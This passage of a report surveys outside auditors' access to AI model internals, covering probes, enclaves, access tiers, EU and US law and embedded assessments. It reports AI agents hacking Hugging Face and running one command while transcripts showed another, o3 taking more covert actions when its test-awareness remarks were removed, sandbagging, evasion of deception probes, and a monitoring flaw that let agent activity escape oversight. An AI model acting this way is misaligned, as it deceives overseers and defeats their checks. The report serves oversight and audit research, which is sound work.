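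None of these methods shows that the developer isn't running something else elsewhere. *Auditor in a box* explains that an enclave can prove that an agreed check took place, but not that nothing happens outside that check. The paper recommends that auditors with access to the developer's systems return regularly to confirm that the checks are still connected to the real product.

### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

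Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models as strong evidence that about half had seen benchmark questions during training. A model that has seen the questions may score well without being any safer. An auditor who sends test questions through an ordinary interface reveals them to the developer.

In a probe audit, the probe's training examples and weights also need protection. A developer who knew which sentences an auditor used to define deception could train the model to produce harmless-looking embeddings for those sentences. This could also happen unintentionally if the developer used the probe in routine testing, because engineers might keep choosing the versions that scored well, including ones that only evaded the probe.

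Secrecy can make results harder to review. Suppose the enclave releases an AUC of 0.95 for a probe meant to detect lies, but the developer suspects that the probe detects the instruction to lie instead. To check, the developer would want to see the test messages. *Auditor in a box* suggests an appeals process. The developer could propose a second question whose answer could show that the first result was misleading, and the enclave would run it under the same rules. In this case, the enclave could apply the probe to honest replies that follow an instruction to lie and release the share that the probe flags as lies.

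### What an auditor loses with scores alone

An auditor with raw embeddings can investigate a surprising AUC by trying other layers, training control probes on shuffled labels, and checking whether the errors have something in common. The audit of Google's chest X-ray model started with this kind of exploration. In an enclave that releases only agreed results, each new analysis may need a new approval. At the pace of the 2024 trial, 50 separate analyses would take more than 22 hours of joint meetings.

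The auditor can avoid much of this by asking for more at the start. One approved program could test all 40 layers, repeat each test with shuffled labels, and return 80 numbers. Practising on an open model first would help the auditor decide what to ask for. The mock model from the fourth step can't be used for this because its weights are made up, so its embeddings contain no useful patterns. The auditor still can't plan for unexpected findings.

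Letting the auditor type new commands into a running enclave would restore some of this freedom but create a new security problem. *INTCC* (2026) explains that both sides usually know an enclave's program in advance, and the main threat is the cloud company. Once a user can issue new commands, the user becomes a threat too, because a series of permitted commands can extract private data. The data's owner would want a complete log of the commands, but that would reveal the user's methods. *INTCC* therefore aims to check that each session follows agreed rules without revealing those methods.

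Researchers can already run experiments on large open models remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) presents a service for doing this. A researcher writes code that lists which internal values to record or change, sends it to the service, and gets the requested values back. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, has US government funding and offers models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible European service.

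These services let users steer a model and compute gradients as well as read embeddings. The Bau Lab, which develops NNsight, calls this structured access, meaning controlled use of a model without possession of its weights. NDIF's models are public, so the service doesn't have to limit how many raw embeddings users save. A developer with a private model would need to add limits on what the service returns. The 2024 trial's report suggests combining NNsight with enclaves so that auditors could propose experiments without learning the details of a model's design.

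## What access do policy researchers ask for, and what do auditors get?

In *Structured Access* (2022), the governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access as a way to release models without publishing their weights. A basic interface is enough for customers who only want answers, but a researcher studying how the model produces those answers needs one that gives more access to the model.

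In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access researchers would need. According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Bucknall and Trager distinguished several kinds of access, including sampling replies, inspecting the model, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Reading embeddings is a form of inspection. They also found "little clarity regarding the functionality that would be most useful" to researchers, and most later proposals try to clarify this.

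### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor can't audit a model rigorously from its replies alone. Hurel and colleagues summarise two of their reasons. The first is that an auditor can try only a limited number of inputs, and the auditor's own assumptions influence which ones. The second is that an auditor who doesn't know how the model was designed may attribute an answer to the wrong cause.

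In the same year, Cen and Alur concluded that auditors should get at least black-box access to the trained model. They thought this reasonably balanced the needs of an audit against protecting trade secrets and personal data. Auditors could get more access, depending on what they were trying to establish.

These two positions are compatible, because Cen and Alur set a minimum and Casper and colleagues describe what a thorough audit takes. The minimum is enough for the New York hiring audit described at the start, since the auditor only has to compare selection rates. It may not be enough when a model's replies conceal information the model has learned. In practice, making black-box access the norm would probably require an auditor who wants embeddings to explain why replies aren't enough, whereas the developer would have to justify a refusal if Casper and colleagues are right.

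### Three levels of access

Early in 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, to make negotiations over access more concrete. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to study it.

At the first level, evaluators query the model before release. They also get earlier versions from training, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model's raw written reasoning, and they can switch off the safety filters. They have at least 20 business days. The second level adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, log probabilities, control over how the model picks its next token, and the safety filters' responses. Only the third level includes full access to activations, along with gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluators define, and details of the training data.

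Charnock and colleagues put full activations in the top access level. This is odd, because their general list of access types counts observing activations as grey-box, and grey-box access is supposed to define the second level. They seem to have followed precedent. They matched their levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. OpenAI had already let outsiders fine-tune models and see log probabilities, so those counted as the state of the art. Full activations went into the top level because no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

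The ranking is therefore weak evidence about risk. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals and learn which data removes them most efficiently, while one who can only read embeddings can't change the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct a model, but embedding access doesn't include gradients.

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, adopted the three levels but separated reading a model's internals from changing them. In their version, an evaluator at the second level can read selected activations, which is the closest match to embedding access in any of these schemes. Their third level includes all the activations and the weights. An evaluator who could read every weight could copy the model, so a developer might reasonably agree to share every embedding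 and still refuse third-level access.

### Levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues first consider how much confidence an audit should give, then work out what access it needs. They define four AI Assurance Levels. They stress that their own cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access to the model | Typical length | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies, raw reasoning and token scores from several versions | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
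| 2 | Grey-box | Months | $1 million or more |
| 3 | White-box | Years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | White-box, with tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors would use the model's internals to look for sandbagging and check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. The fourth level is meant to let auditors detect deliberate deception and could be used to verify compliance with a treaty.

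Embeddings would be useful from the second level up, but they are a small part of the access at that level. Second-level auditors also reproduce some of the company's own tests, read its safety documents and records of computing use, and interview staff. An auditor with only embeddings wouldn't reach even the first level, which requires the model's replies and some company documents.

Brundage and colleagues want all this because an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. They call one version of this mistake portfolio blindness. For example, an auditor might examine a public chatbot's embeddings and find nothing wrong, while the company's engineers use an unreleased model with fewer safeguards. Better access to the chatbot wouldn't reveal the problem.

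The numbered levels also differ between schemes. Brundage and colleagues include token scores at their first level, while Charnock and colleagues put log probabilities in their second and full access to the raw scores in their third. A promise of "level 2 access" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer names the scheme.

### Activations by default

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, makes the strongest request for embeddings. Apollo Research tests frontier models for deception and worries that evaluation awareness makes the results unreliable. It therefore wants evaluators to receive intermediate activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested.

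It also asks that if a company steers its model to make it less aware of being tested, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, outside evaluators be able to do something equivalent. More generally, it asks that outsiders get every kind of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Apollo Research also tells evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested. Under that assumption, every frontier model meets the condition for the default, so the default is in effect a request for activations in all evaluations of deception and loss of control.

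As evidence, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview showed far more unstated than stated awareness. This is less helpful to an auditor with embeddings alone than it seems, because the finding came from the verbalizer, which an outsider couldn't have built from embeddings alone. The request for equal access is more convincing. If Anthropic needed these tools to understand its own test results, outsiders who check those results will probably need them too.

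### Does anyone think embeddings are enough?

None of these proposals treats embedding access as a sensible place to stop.

| Proposal | Where reading embeddings falls | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | Above the minimum | More access where the purpose of the audit calls for it |
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box, short of what a rigorous audit needs | Gradients, fine-tuning, documents |
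| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box as a type, but full access only at the third of three levels | Gradients, custom fine-tuning, training data details |
| Hurel and colleagues | Selected activations at the second level, all at the third | Fine-tuning, then the weights |
| Brundage and colleagues | Second of four levels | Company documents, interviews, continuous monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Default for suspected sandbagging or evaluation awareness | Raw reasoning, fine-tuning, steering |

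Nor does anyone propose giving auditors embeddings without replies.

Goyal and colleagues come closest to supporting embeddings-only access, since their lie detectors gained little from any layer after the first one they received. But they compared amounts of read-only access and didn't test steering, gradients or fine-tuning, so their results don't show that these add little. They conclude that the right access depends on the task and on what else the auditor has.

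One could still defend embedding access as a compromise. It changes nothing in the model, a developer can limit it by layer, input and number of queries, and it would let most outside evaluators do more than they can now. But these reasons support it only as a first step, and auditors would also need a way to request steering when they find something suspicious with a probe.

### Developers' objections

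Developers have reasons to hesitate besides the risk of imitation and the loss of private text. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including stolen login details, accidental exposure, and access that continues after an evaluation has ended. Even a well-intentioned evaluator may have poor security, which puts the developer's secrets at risk.

Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another in memory, without copying a file. Other industries deal with this by restricting people as well as data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the United States, for a year after leaving the job, certain senior bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they examined. In patent cases, experts read the other side's source code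 on a secured computer in a lawyer's office and take no copies away. In its summary of Casper and colleagues' paper, Apollo Research calls such concerns "serious and important" but suggests similar remedies, such as a secure room or software that runs an evaluator's algorithms without letting anyone copy the model's internals.

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

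P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with what the owner requires, R_M:

P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

For example, an auditor may need embeddings whose number of dimensions reveals the model's width, while the developer wants to read the auditor's prompts to check for misuse. Shortening the vectors would hide the width, but the auditor would still have to reveal the prompts. An enclave could keep both the width and the prompts private.

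Another valid objection is that outside evaluations take staff time. Someone at the company has to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts, supervise them and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Providing embeddings would add to this work, since the developer would have to build a way to record them. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single member of staff to coordinate the evaluation, which would help most after the first few evaluations.

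Companies may also fear what an evaluator will find. A court could order an evaluator to hand over its records, much as a US federal court made Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While audits remain voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that developers have to accept most of this risk, because an audit that couldn't find anything embarrassing wouldn't reassure anyone.

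Trade secrets and security are good reasons to control how auditors read embeddings, but weaker reasons to refuse access entirely, especially if the auditor works on the company's premises or receives only scores. Concerns about staff time and embarrassment apply to any serious audit.

### The European Union

The EU has the most explicit rules on access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when a company hasn't supplied enough information. The Commission can request access through an interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a company that doesn't provide it. The article doesn't mention embeddings, but the wording seems broad enough to cover them. The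 article gives no rights to auditors the Commission hasn't appointed.

For other auditors, the relevant text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Apollo Research reads Appendix 3.4, which covers model evaluation teams, as requiring adequate access for in-house evaluators, including access to the model's written reasoning and, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and token scores. The appendix also treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

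Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well. It is unclear whether those evaluators are also entitled to activations, and the three groups who have written about it read the Code differently. Hurel and colleagues say signatories have committed to giving outsiders access to internal components where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access is the minimum for outsiders and white-box access is beyond the current state of the art. Apollo Research asks governments to clarify the matter, which suggests it doesn't think the existing text settles it.

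The generous reading has some support, because Appendix 3.5 has outsiders evaluate models under the same Appendix 3 that lists activations and gradients. But the Code's rules on monitoring a model after release weigh against it. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, these rules entitle outside evaluators to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to the written reasoning, but not to activations. Even under the generous reading, the words "as appropriate" would leave the developer room to refuse. An outside auditor can therefore cite the Code when asking for embeddings but can't count on getting them.

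### American laws and bills

American state laws mostly regulate what companies publish and report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to provide a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. Internal use means a company's own use of a model, for instance to write code.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Neither law appears to give outside auditors the right to query a model or read its embeddings.

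Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements, as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). One of the requirements is that developers publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

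A compliance auditor mainly checks whether a company does what the law and its own framework require. If the company promises in its framework that outsiders will examine the model's activations, the auditor can ask whether they did, but if it promises only tests of the model's replies, the auditor may have no reason to look inside the model. The effect on access will therefore depend largely on what companies write in their frameworks.

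Congress is considering three main AI proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would set up a federal regulator and evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be well placed to ask for embeddings, but their placement alone wouldn't entitle them to any, and the article mentions no such right in any of the three proposals.

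### What outside evaluators have received

Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, which gave them little more than the model's replies. A few government institutes had seen models' written reasoning or internal documents, but access to anything deeper was "highly limited".

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access that external evaluators had to OpenAI's GPT-5. The deepest access any of them received was to versions with the safety filters switched off or without training to refuse harmful requests. No evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They knew of no company that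 had offered more than the 20 business days in the Code.

Time matters particularly for embeddings. Few teams could collect labelled examples, train a probe and check it properly in a week unless they had already built and tested their probes on another model. If a developer agreed to release embeddings for five days before a launch, the access would be less useful to most auditors than it sounds.

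Auditors generally lack deep access, but safety filters are an exception. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British and American government institutes test several versions of their filters and see the scores the filters assign. The companies also shared known weaknesses and design details, all of which could help an attacker. So they have been willing to reveal sensitive information when it helped outsiders find faults the companies wanted to fix.

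Companies also influence what the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company supports evaluators in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review".

### Embedded assessments

In 2026, evaluators began to work inside AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and define it as access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to what employees doing similar work have.

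The first took place at Anthropic in March. One person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, which excluded it from monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitoring also missed helper agents that other agents had started.

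These faults were in the software around the model, so no probe would have found them. They are good evidence for letting auditors work on site, but they don't show whether embeddings are useful to them.

The second was the six-day review at OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions about the data and to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

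The investigators had seven agreed questions to answer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but adds that nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response.

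OpenAI shared the agents' raw reasoning with METR and gave it unusually high usage limits for analysing it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of the free computing credits it accepted. It needed the credits because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The investigators' access was considerably limited. They could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues note, or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had over a hundred. In return, the investigators could state whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that nothing important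 to their conclusions was missing except where the report indicated it.

METR says its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by the conclusions. Still, an investigator who depends on companies' goodwill for future invitations isn't fully independent, even if unpaid.

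Embeddings might have helped here. The agents had found a way to run one command while their transcript showed another, and METR saw this trick in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators could have run the transcripts through the model again, collected the embeddings and tested whether a deception probe flagged the passages where agents planned it. The agents often discussed the trick openly in their reasoning, which would have supplied labels. The investigators couldn't try this because they didn't have access to the model.

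The law would not have required OpenAI to allow any of it. Goyal and colleagues explain that the breach didn't even trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

### What the companies have promised

Since the investigation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's head has committed to an ongoing arrangement. The heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board.

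To judge whether a model is aligned, the paper suggests that evaluators look at versions saved during training, written reasoning, training environments and transcripts. It doesn't list activations or make a particular case for embeddings. But it recommends that evaluators have the same access as the company's senior alignment researchers, so if those researchers use probes or steer the model, evaluators could ask to do so too. It also recommends that a developer give reasons when it refuses a request, which would at least put the refusal on record.

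### Has anyone outside had white-box access to a closed model?

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. This still appears to be true of frontier models, based on the public record. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring system, and its work at OpenAI relied mainly on transcripts and messages. The double-blind test of Gemini used only prompts and replies. Pour Demain recorded embeddings, but from a model whose weights were already public. Anthropic's own staff ran the steering experiments on Mythos Preview.

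In one project, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The model took covert actions nearly twice as often when they removed its remarks about being tested. Apollo Research points out that ordinary black-box access doesn't allow such edits. However, the project edited only the model's text, not its activations.

The public record could be incomplete because companies and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. For example, a government institute could have steered a closed model without anyone announcing it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on published information.

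Embedding access has a longer history. When Glocker and colleagues audited Google's chest X-ray model in 2022, they used the same interface as any customer, without a special agreement, an enclave or on-site access. An auditor who wanted a chatbot's embeddings would need the developer to open an interface that its customers have never had, and no law clearly requires the developer to do so.
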